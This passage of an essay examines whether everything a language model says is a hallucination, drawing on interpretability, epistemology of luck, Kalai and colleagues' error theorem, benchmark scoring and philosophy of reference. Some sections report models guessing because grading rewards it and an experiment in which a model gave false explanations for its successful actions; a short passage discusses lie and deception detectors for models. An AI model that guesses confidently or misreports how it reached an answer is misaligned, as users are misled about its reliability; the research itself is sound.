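Suppose a town elects a new mayor the day after a model's training ends, and the new mayor takes office on a Tuesday. On Monday, the model correctly names the old mayor all ten times it is asked who the mayor is. The features for a known name are active, and a probe rates the answer as true. On Tuesday, the model gives the same answer with the same signals, because nothing inside it has changed, but the answer is now false.

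These signals reflect whether the model has learned something about the subject, or how strongly its training favours one answer. None of them is a check against the world, because such a check would have come out differently on Tuesday. Text about mayors and capitals is more often right than wrong, so what a model has learned well tends to be true, and the signals track truth to that extent. For closed-book answering, the second premise of the argument for the universal claim therefore still holds, even where the stronger reading of the first premise fails.

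A signal of uncertainty is also not evidence of dishonesty. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander likened active deception features to failing a lie detector test, but none of the experiments described here found such features during a hallucination. The closest finding is a feature that Ferrando and colleagues identified in a small Gemma assistant. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones and scored 0.73 at telling them apart. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. That suggests the feature reflects uncertainty, which is closer to Alexander's picture of a student guessing than to lying.

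The Karpathy case is nearly the reverse of what Alexander describes. The model gave its false answer because features for having an answer were active. It would be odd to say that a student who sincerely mixes up two authors knows he is bluffing.

Lie detectors for models also have weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers their failures with role-play and the spurious correlations they pick up, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to fiction or play-acting, which involve saying false things without lying. Researchers would need to rule that out before concluding from such a feature that a model represents its answer as false.

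### Whether a model represents propositions

Some philosophers and psychologists think discussions of truth signals overlook a more basic deficiency in the models. In a 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that models hallucinate because "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. On his view, a model holds only blends of things that tend to occur together, so its output is always plausible but not always factual.

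*Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that truth can't constrain what language models generate because they represent meaning at the level of tokens. A proposition, which is what a sentence asserts, can be true or false, but a single word such as "Canberra" can't. The article concludes that models have nothing to which truth could apply. It calls this the "truth representation problem" and distinguishes it from the problem that training text contains falsehoods.

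The Obama error fits this diagnosis very well, because the model links "Obama" and "Chicago" but has not kept track of how they are related. Orgad and colleagues did not find a general truth signal, which also fits. If a network stored propositions and marked the true ones, a probe for that mark should work on any subject.

But the diagnosis has more trouble explaining correct answers. A model that only blended things that go together should give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, his place of study and the answer to any other question about him that calls for a city. To answer "Honolulu" to one question and "Chicago" to another, it has to store an association that includes the relation as well as the two names. If it does, it's less clear what is still missing. A defender of the article could reply that the model has no way of treating the combination as true. Yet in Ferrando and colleagues'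 experiments, a feature that tracks whether the model can get facts right affected whether it asserted them, so it constrained generation, though indirectly.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about finding propositions in models. According to *Language Without Propositions*, he looks for them in the network's middle layers and draws on "radical interpretation", which means working out what a system believes and wants from facts about it, without assuming in advance what its states mean. The article objects that Chalmers plays down how common hallucinations are, and that further training can disturb whatever structures he finds. It proposes that engineers build simple propositions into the basic layer of a model's representations.

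Frequent errors don't settle the question, since people hold many false beliefs and still represent propositions. Looking at how a model combines facts may help. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which the prompt didn't name, and that these combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The model seems to have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to reach another fact. But the researchers also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", of the sort Pinker has in mind, and both routes contributed to the answer.

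## Whether correct answers are a matter of luck

Geuter says that a language model's true statements are true by accident, and Bender says that they are true by chance. Birthdays are a good way to test this, because nobody can work one out from other facts about a person. Someone who guesses blindly has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting each birthday right. In a quiz on 100 people's birthdays, she would get about 0.27 right on average, and three or more in fewer than 3 quizzes out of 1,000. Blind guessing therefore wouldn't plausibly explain a model getting 60 right.

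That rules out blind guessing, but an answer can also be right by accident in a subtler way. The writer in Cairo who puts "sunny" in every weather report is right on most days, but still seems lucky on any particular day. Philosophers have proposed several tests for ruling out this kind of luck, and whether a model's answer passes them depends on the question.

### Four tests for luck

In the 1970s, Alvin Goldman proposed a test of reliability, which a belief passes if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. A woman who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it shows is right about the time, but only by luck, because a stopped clock usually shows the wrong time.

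A model that correctly states Einstein's birthday isn't just lucky, because models seldom get a fact wrong when their training text mentions it often, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A correct guess at Adam Kalai's birthday is lucky, since such guesses are right about once in 365 times. But this distinction depends on how we describe the process that produced the answer. "Predicting the next token" describes both cases, and that process has a mixed record. "Recalling a date that thousands of documents repeat" describes only the Einstein case, and that process has a very good record. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. People who say everything a model writes is a hallucination use the broadest description. It is accurate, but it doesn't tell a user whether she has asked the kind of question that models answer reliably, which is what she most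 needs to know.

Under the sensitivity test Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, a belief passes only if the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. A fuel gauge stuck at half full shows the right level when the tank is half full, but it would show the same level if the tank were empty. The Cairo writer fails the test in the same way, however good his record is.

If Einstein had been born on 15 March instead of 14 March, his biographers would presumably have written 15 March, and a model trained on their books would have given that date. The guess about Kalai's birthday would have been the same whatever the real date was. Models are less reliable about things that change, such as who a town's mayor is, but so is a resident who hasn't seen the news.

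Duncan Pritchard prefers safety. A belief is safe if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. For example, a man copies a phone number from a wet note and reads a smudged digit as a 3. It is a 3, but he could just as easily have read it as an 8, so his belief isn't safe.

If we ask a model for Einstein's birthday again, the answer will probably stay the same, whereas a guess about Kalai's will probably change. Always choosing the most likely token would make the guess repeatable too, but the same method would still go wrong on the next obscure person. Safety has to cover such similar questions, because otherwise any correct guess in arithmetic would count as safe. Someone who draws 391 out of a hat as the answer to 17 × 23 is lucky, even though her belief could not have been false.

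A reworded question is another kind of nearby case. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides a model's errors into "semantic illusions", which disappear when someone asks an equivalent question in other words, and "confabulations", which recur in every wording. (Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily.) If rewording the question removes the error, the model had the information. But its correct answer is unsafe in Pritchard's sense, because the user could easily have chosen the wording that produces the error.

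Pritchard also separates luck in whether a belief is true from luck in getting the evidence for it. Someone who happens to overhear a confession was lucky to be there, but she now knows who did it. Similarly, it may be a fluke that a training set included the one obituary that gave a person's birthday. If the model stored the date and recalls it, the answer isn't lucky in the sense that rules out knowledge.

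Ernest Sosa asks whether a success came from competence. An archer may hit the target because she aimed well, or because one gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. The answer about Einstein looks like the well-aimed shot if the model recalled it from what it had learned, and the internal differences between recall and invention suggest that such recall does happen. The lucky guess about Kalai is correct, but not because of any such ability.

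Whether a process aims at truth is a separate question from whether its true results are lucky. A defender of "accident" can object that the archer is trying to hit the target, whereas a model trained on likely text isn't trying to be accurate. But a forger who copies signatures may care only about money, and the likeness is still no accident. Under each of the four tests, some of a model's correct answers are lucky and others are not.

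### Producing true statements and recognising them

Language models make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, which would not be expected if correct answers were generally accidents. Kalai and colleagues explain this pattern by showing that a base model that would do badly at recognising true statements must also produce false ones.

They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are false statements, picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Anyone can turn a base model into a judge for this test. If there are E plausible false statements altogether, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

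e ≥ 2c − V/E − δ,

where e is the share of the model's output that is false, c is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong, and V is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often real text lies above the threshold and how often the model's own text does.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share q of the false statements. There are qE of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so together the model gives them a probability of at least q. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects true statements that make up a share m of real text. A calibrated model must put about m of its probability below the threshold. True statements below the threshold account for at most V/E of that probability, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, and false statements account for the rest. The model therefore produces falsehoods at a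 rate of at least q + m − V/E − δ. Half the test items are true and half are false, so c is (q + m)/2, which gives the formula.

Suppose a language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, with each person mentioned equally often. It has 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has memorised 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. It gives 80 per cent of its probability to the memorised birthdays and spreads the remaining 20 per cent evenly over every possible date for the other 200 people.

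Each of those 73,000 possibilities falls just below the threshold, so the judge rejects the 200 true ones along with the false ones. It gets a fifth of the true items wrong and none of the false ones, so c is 0.1. V/E is 1/364, about 0.003, and δ is 0. The formula therefore implies that at least 19.7 per cent of the model's output is false. The actual figure is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9 per cent.

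The model could avoid every error by never mentioning those 200 people. Abstaining in this way would put all of its output above the threshold, compared with 80 per cent of real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. But training on text prediction discourages this solution, because whenever δ is large, rescaling the probabilities on one side of the threshold would improve the predictions. Post-training does not discourage a large δ in this way. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and worse calibration afterwards.

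### Facts that turn up once

Nobody has a list of the birthdays missing from a real training set, so Kalai and colleagues estimate how many there are using an idea of Alan Turing's, which is to count the things that have appeared exactly once. If 20 per cent of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about 20 per cent of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

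The full theorem subtracts terms that shrink as the training set grows. If 20 per cent of facts appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and about 19 per cent with a billion. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, as birthdays nearly are. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many other facts the text left out, and the theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the once-mentioned facts wrong.

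Kalai and colleagues, in their summary for general readers, compare this with training a program on photographs of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, because they look different, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph, however advanced it is. Language models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open because spelling and brackets also follow consistent patterns.

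This is strong evidence that correct answers are not all accidents. Errors of this kind occur where the training text contained little or no relevant information, and correct answers are common where it contained plenty. This pattern also explains why people who test chatbots on obscure birthdays and dissertation titles find the claim about accidents plausible.

Some errors come from a model's inability to represent a pattern rather than from missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether a sentence containing "was completely out of" began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of letters in this category. The model reads "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens instead of eight letters.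 DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Limited memory may cause errors too. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a system that must rate its confidence that a statement is a fact, when the facts are random and too many to store. Under the usual measure of prediction error, the best use of the space gives the same high confidence to every fact and to some statements that aren't facts. No confidence cut-off can remove those errors without also removing the facts. The setting is idealised, but the result suggests that even if a model had an incentive to answer "I don't know" more often, it could still be confidently wrong about some things.

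### Why a model guesses

The birthday answers came from an assistant that could have declined to answer. To explain why it didn't, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers grade models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than declining, and over thousands of questions it scores slightly better. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

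They propose deducting points for wrong answers. Let p be the model's chance of being right, and k the cost of a wrong answer. On average, an answer then earns

p − (1 − p)k,

and declining earns 0. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some level t. The two options must be equally good when p equals t, so t = (1 − t)k, which gives k = t/(1 − t). Putting this back into the first expression and simplifying gives (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

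A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent (although the paper prints 2), and 9 points at 90 per cent. A random guess at a birthday gains an average of 0.003 points under ordinary marking, and loses an average of 0.99 points when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the confidence threshold in each question, including in the main tests that developers compete on. The same model can then do best at every threshold by answering when it is confident enough and declining otherwise, without having to give its confidence as a percentage.

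This explains well why developers have had little reason to discourage guessing, but it doesn't show how much less models would guess if the tests changed. OpenAI produced a model that declined to answer far more often while the old scoring was still standard, so developers can act without waiting for new tests.

### Closed-book scores

Kalai and colleagues compare that model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with an older one, o4-mini. Both answered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions that each have one undisputed answer. OpenAI chose questions that were hard for its models at the time. Graders mark each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The first three columns below come from OpenAI, and the other two can be calculated from them.

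| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions answered | Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone. It answered about twice as many questions as the newer model, and for every hundred questions asked, it got only two more right but 49 more wrong. The newer model's success rate on the questions it attempted was nearly double the older model's, so it must have had some information about which questions it could answer. Even so, more than half of its answers were wrong, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher than both models under the last scoring rule.

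*AA-Omniscience* (2025) builds that penalty into its main score. The test has 6,000 questions from professional and academic fields, and models answer them without looking anything up. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining. When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, meaning the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

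GPT-5, in its "high" reasoning setting, and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each answering 39 per cent of the questions correctly. The paper gives their hallucination rates as 81 and 64 per cent respectively, but these are shares of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all the questions. GPT-5 didn't get 61 per cent of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of those, which is about half of all the questions. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 per cent of all the questions.

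Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B had lower accuracy but also low hallucination rates, because they guessed less. Kalai and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A small model that has learned no Māori can just reply that it hasn't when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

Both sets of results date from 2025, and developers have released newer models since. The questions are also much harder than those people usually ask a chatbot, so the error rates don't carry over to everyday use. But the differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one. They would be hard to explain if right answers came by chance, since all the models would then score about the same.

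### What the inevitability theorems prove

Some people cite mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable as if they supported the claim that everything a language model writes is a hallucination. The best known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a computer program that returns one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that gives the single correct answer to each. It counts the model as hallucinating if even one of its answers is wrong.

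Their proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They number all the models and all the questions, then choose the correct answers so that each model gets the question with its own number wrong. If model 1 says yes to question 1, for example, the correct answer is no. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A variation on the proof sets the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5 then gets question 5 and every later question wrong, so it makes infinitely many errors.

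The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. It shows that every model would get some possible truth wrong, but not how often a chatbot is wrong about real facts, such as the capital of Australia. The result also applies to any program that always gives an answer, including a search engine or a pocket calculator, so it can't support Karpathy's contrast between language models and search engines.

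Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination differently. They count "I don't know" as an error whenever the correct answer is something else. But some questions are too hard to compute, such as what a securely encrypted message says, and a model that answers "I don't know" to them hasn't made anything up.

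In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice. They point out that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets question 21 and every later question wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user will see an error only about once in a million questions.

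They also prove that a suitable training method and enough good data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires some advance knowledge of how long the questions will be, but no assumptions about grammar or meaning. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the method, not the limit Xu and colleagues proved.

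The conclusion about fault seems right. The positive theorem is less reassuring than its title suggests, because it doesn't show that anyone could collect "enough" data. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model must have seen nearly all the ones people will ask about. Suzuki and colleagues also treat the correct answers as fixed, so their result doesn't cover facts that change, such as who a city's mayor is.

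Another argument locates the problem in estimation itself. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, even a model with unlimited capacity that minimises its training error can hallucinate, because the best estimate may be an average. If half the good answers to a question are near 0 and half are near 10, then 5 gives the smallest average squared error, though no good answer is anywhere near 5. They call an output a hallucination if it is improbable on every reading of what the question was after, meaning that its probability is never above some small number δ. (This δ has nothing to do with the one that measures miscalibration.)

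The averaging example is convincing for systems that output a single number or picture. A chatbot doesn't normally average its possible answers, because it computes a probability for each token and picks one of the tokens. Liu and colleagues say their results extend to the measure used to train language models, under which the ideal model reproduces the true distribution of answers. But Kalai and colleagues note that a base model that exactly matched an error-free distribution would make no errors.

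Liu and colleagues' definition can also count good answers as hallucinations. If a question has 1,000 equally good answers, each has a probability of 0.001, so with δ set at 0.01 all of them would count as hallucinations. They prove that hallucination occurs for some distributions of answers, and that it has a minimum rate under further assumptions. An output that is probable on at least one reading of the question doesn't count, so even under this definition only some outputs are hallucinations.

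### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A better case for luck comes from experiments in which a model succeeds but gives a false account of why. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 try to speed up ten small programs by changing how a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, handled them. In each round the model saw a few hardware measurements, proposed a reason for the slowness, chose one of 12 changes and saw the result. He counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

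The actions succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the explanations 41 per cent. In one case the model recommended a change on the grounds that it would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to about 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of these failures stayed at about 22.2 per cent.

In a second experiment, the model adjusted the settings used to train a small image-recognition network, and could see directly whether training was going well. 90 per cent of its explanations succeeded, but only 60 per cent of its actions did. It once correctly identified a change of training method as the cause of some instability, but its remedy increased the network's error on new images by about half.

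Chacón Sartori calls the successes with the compiler lucky in Pritchard's sense, and says that in Sosa's terms the model was accurate without showing competence. But he explains the 72 per cent by pointing to decades of sound advice about compilers in the training text. If so, the success wasn't luck. A cook who has a wrong theory of yeast but follows her grandmother's bread recipe isn't lucky when the loaf rises, because the recipe works and she will probably succeed again tomorrow.

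To find out whether the model succeeded by luck, we would have to compare its success rate with that of randomly chosen changes, and the gap between 72 and 41 doesn't measure that. The figures are also rough, because an explanation could be right without affecting the measurement, or wrong when the measurement happened to move. Chacón Sartori allows for an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points. In a side test that varied how much history the model could see, the average success rate of its actions never rose above about 33 per cent, so the 72 may depend heavily on the set-up. The experiments do show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how a model got its answer, so someone who accepts a correct answer because the explanation sounds good may be right by luck, even if the model wasn't.

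Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a trustworthy answer must be correct and also have a justification that people can examine. They describe a model's responses as largely "a product of chance and reinforcement", and argue that higher accuracy makes text more plausible without giving it any better basis.

The argument about plausibility goes too far, because a SimpleQA grader marks a wrong date as wrong even if it is plausible. The argument about justification conflicts with the view of philosophers like Goldman, who think a reliable process is enough for knowledge even if nobody can state the reasons. Most people can't say where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and we don't usually conclude that they don't know it. Still, a stranger who hears the answer needs some reason to think the process is reliable for that kind of question, and the answer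 alone doesn't provide one.

Li and colleagues' most practical point is what they call the accuracy paradox. As a model gets better, users trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors may do more harm. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a user checks 90% of its answers. On average, one error per 100 answers gets past her. Its successor gets only 3 in 100 wrong, but she checks only a third of its answers, so two errors get past her. More errors get through only if the share of answers she leaves unchecked grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the unchecked share grows more than sixfold, while the error rate falls to about a third. If she had kept checking 90%, only 0.3 errors per 100 answers would have got past her with the better model.

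## Whether training on text connects a model to the world

Geuter complains that a model has only its training text and no sensor data, and Glassner complains that no mechanism determines whether a word it picks refers to anything real. They could mean that the model's words aren't about anything, so readers are wrong to take "Canberra" in an answer as the name of a city. Or they could mean that nothing keeps the model's statements about Canberra accurate. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether the words refer, and their answers are of limited help in judging accuracy.

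### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry she looks up contains only more strings of characters, so she never learns which string refers to a river or a horse.

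Harnad had in mind the programs of his day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. His solution was to tie the symbols to representations that come from the senses. A language model works with long lists of numbers instead, and training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. But the lists record only how words occur with other words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem comes up again.

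The best-known modern version of the worry that text alone doesn't connect a model to the world comes from a 2020 paper by Alexander Koller and Emily Bender, who says that models are right by chance. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller thought it would fail when someone asked about objects it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

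Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions. This doesn't quite refute the octopus story, because a model's training text has plenty about catapults, whereas the octopus has overheard only two people. But anyone who took the story to predict that models trained on text would fail at ordinary practical questions was wrong.

The failed prediction does not refute the point about meaning. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders may never notice the change, but the octopus's replies still seem to have meaning only for the people reading them. If that is right, fluent conversation could not show that a model's words refer to anything.

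### Names that people pass on

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen think the worry rests on a mistake about how anyone's words come to refer. In their example, a student called Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, though it was Gödel who did. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants left a trail in the sand that looked just like Luke's sentence, it wouldn't be about Peano or anyone else.

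Luke has never met Peano and knows no facts about him, so neither experience nor knowledge can explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam and explain it by the history of the name. People used "Peano" for a particular man, others picked it up from them, and eventually the name reached the sentence that Luke read. What a word refers to can also depend on how experts use it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

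A model's training text has the same kind of history, since people used its words to talk about things, and many of those people had seen the things themselves. A woman who has only read about Canberra can refer to the city through that chain of use, so perhaps a model can too. If so, Geuter's remark that a model has only text would be true but would not show that its words are empty.

Getting a name from other speakers isn't enough to preserve its reference. In Kripke's example, a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He then uses the name for the aardvark, not the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker apparently must belong to the community that uses it and intend, at least implicitly, to use it as they do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention, but they warn against setting a standard that young children would fail.

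They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If Izzy learned to write messages, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" he presumably wants to get out, so his case doesn't help decide whether a model intends anything.

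In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that generated text can have derivative meaning without intentions if the right causal chain connects it to the original text, much as a photocopy of a book means what the book means. They apply this even to n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word by looking at the previous few. If "Shakespeare" in such a program's output refers to the poet, then reference requires very little, and a program can refer to things while being useless as a source of facts.

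### More than a correlation

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a chain of use. First, a state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it, so they also require that evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution kept some cells in the brain's visual area because they respond to edges, so a cell that fires where there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

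They think language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live there. In post-training, developers reward accurate answers, which favours internal states that help produce them. Because accuracy depends on the facts, these states acquire the function of tracking facts. A false answer is then a failure of that function, which a true answer normally isn't. True and false output would therefore differ even if the same process produced both, and Geuter's argument doesn't allow for this difference.

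When raters can't spot an error, training may favour internal states that produce convincing answers rather than accurate ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim that training can connect a model to the world to domains where developers have emphasised accuracy. That claim seems most plausible for capital cities and simple sums, and least plausible for the obscure questions on which models make most of their errors.

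The argument has other critics. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the kind of grounding that matters here is a connection to things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary on the Brains Blog objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated correlation would not change that. This does not address their argument, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

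### Whether meaning needs a speaker's intention

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have none. In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so "bat" must mean the animal when she says it, and her intention seems to give it that meaning. They extend this to all words, because any set of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to settle which one she is using.

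The intentions Hattangadi and Schoubye require are modest enough that a child can have them without being able to describe them. Yet both deny that models have them, partly because "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the equipment. This reason is weak, because only the list the network starts with is the same. Each layer changes the list in light of the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This undermines the claim that nothing in the network distinguishes the two meanings, though the difference isn't itself an intention.

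They have a better argument about a language they call English*. It has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its speakers produce text with exactly the same statistics. A model trained on that text would end up with the same parameters and give the same answers, so the meanings of the words make no difference to the model. This is a serious problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who need the output to be causally sensitive to whether the original text makes sense.

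This objection is weaker against Mandelkern and Linzen. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both can have all the same beliefs about the liquid, yet "water" refers to a different substance on each planet. If people with the same beliefs can refer to different things, two identical models could too.

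Causal origin alone seems insufficient to determine what a name refers to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in a system's output refers to whatever was the main source of the information it received under that name. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that, on this view, if a famous boxer were the main source for "Muhammad", an assistant telling a customer of that name his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The customer's own message seems more likely to fix the reference, which suggests that the causal chain can run through the conversation as well as the training text.

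Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that the output can still be useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer that a bat can will take "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer makes no sense otherwise. She ends up with a true belief. They call this kind of meaning "ersatz meaning" because readers supply it by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it.

If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right that a language model's output is meaningless, the usual argument that all of it is hallucination needs rewording. A meaningless string is neither true nor false, so Geuter could no longer say that some outputs are true by accident. Hattangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, which is close to the narrow sense of the word.

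### Meaning borrowed from people

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. For example, people saw snow and wrote that it was white. A model trained on their text can produce the same sentence, and a reader can connect it with snow. The model uses content that people have already grounded, but has no access of its own to snow.

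They also define hallucination formally. Let h be a person's situation, including her question and what she already knows. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally competent person could draw from reliable content in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the answer is something such a person could have concluded from the content. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues say that such failures are intrinsic to how language models work, but they don't say that every answer fails. They recommend enlarging the set of questions with sound answers through better data, tools and verification.

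Their definition doesn't clearly classify a lucky guess at Adam Kalai's birthday. If a reliable page gives the date, a competent person could have found it, so the guess is sound under their formula. But in a footnote they describe a hallucination as output that the evidence available to the system doesn't warrant, though it may be true by accident. The guess is a hallucination under that description, although it's unclear what counts as evidence for a model answering from stored parameters.

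Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that borrowing meaning from other people is normal. Most people have never seen enriched uranium and rely on others for everything they say about it, yet their words refer to it without an interpreter's help. In their blog post, they concede that a model differs substantially in depending on other people completely. People can connect at least some words with their own experience and use those to learn others, while a model trained only on text has no such words to start from. The two camps disagree about whether borrowed meaning counts as the model's own, but both accept that it comes from people who interacted with the world.

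### Maps of boards, places and dates

Training text can pass on more than names. Researchers led by Kenneth Li trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the network developed an internal record of the board, although it had never received a description of the board or the rules. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board, which shows that it was using the record.

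Other experiments found something similar in models trained on ordinary text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes screens use for them, and it produced good codes for colours they hadn't included. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that simple probes could recover the approximate locations of places and the dates of events from the hidden states of Llama 2 models.

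Later work suggests that such maps can be incomplete. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested what models had learned by training them further on small new tasks. A model that predicted the paths of planets well did not apply Newton's laws when they asked it for the forces. Some of the Othello boards that models reconstructed had wrong pieces but still allowed the right next moves. The models seemed to have learned what their training task required rather than the whole system behind it.

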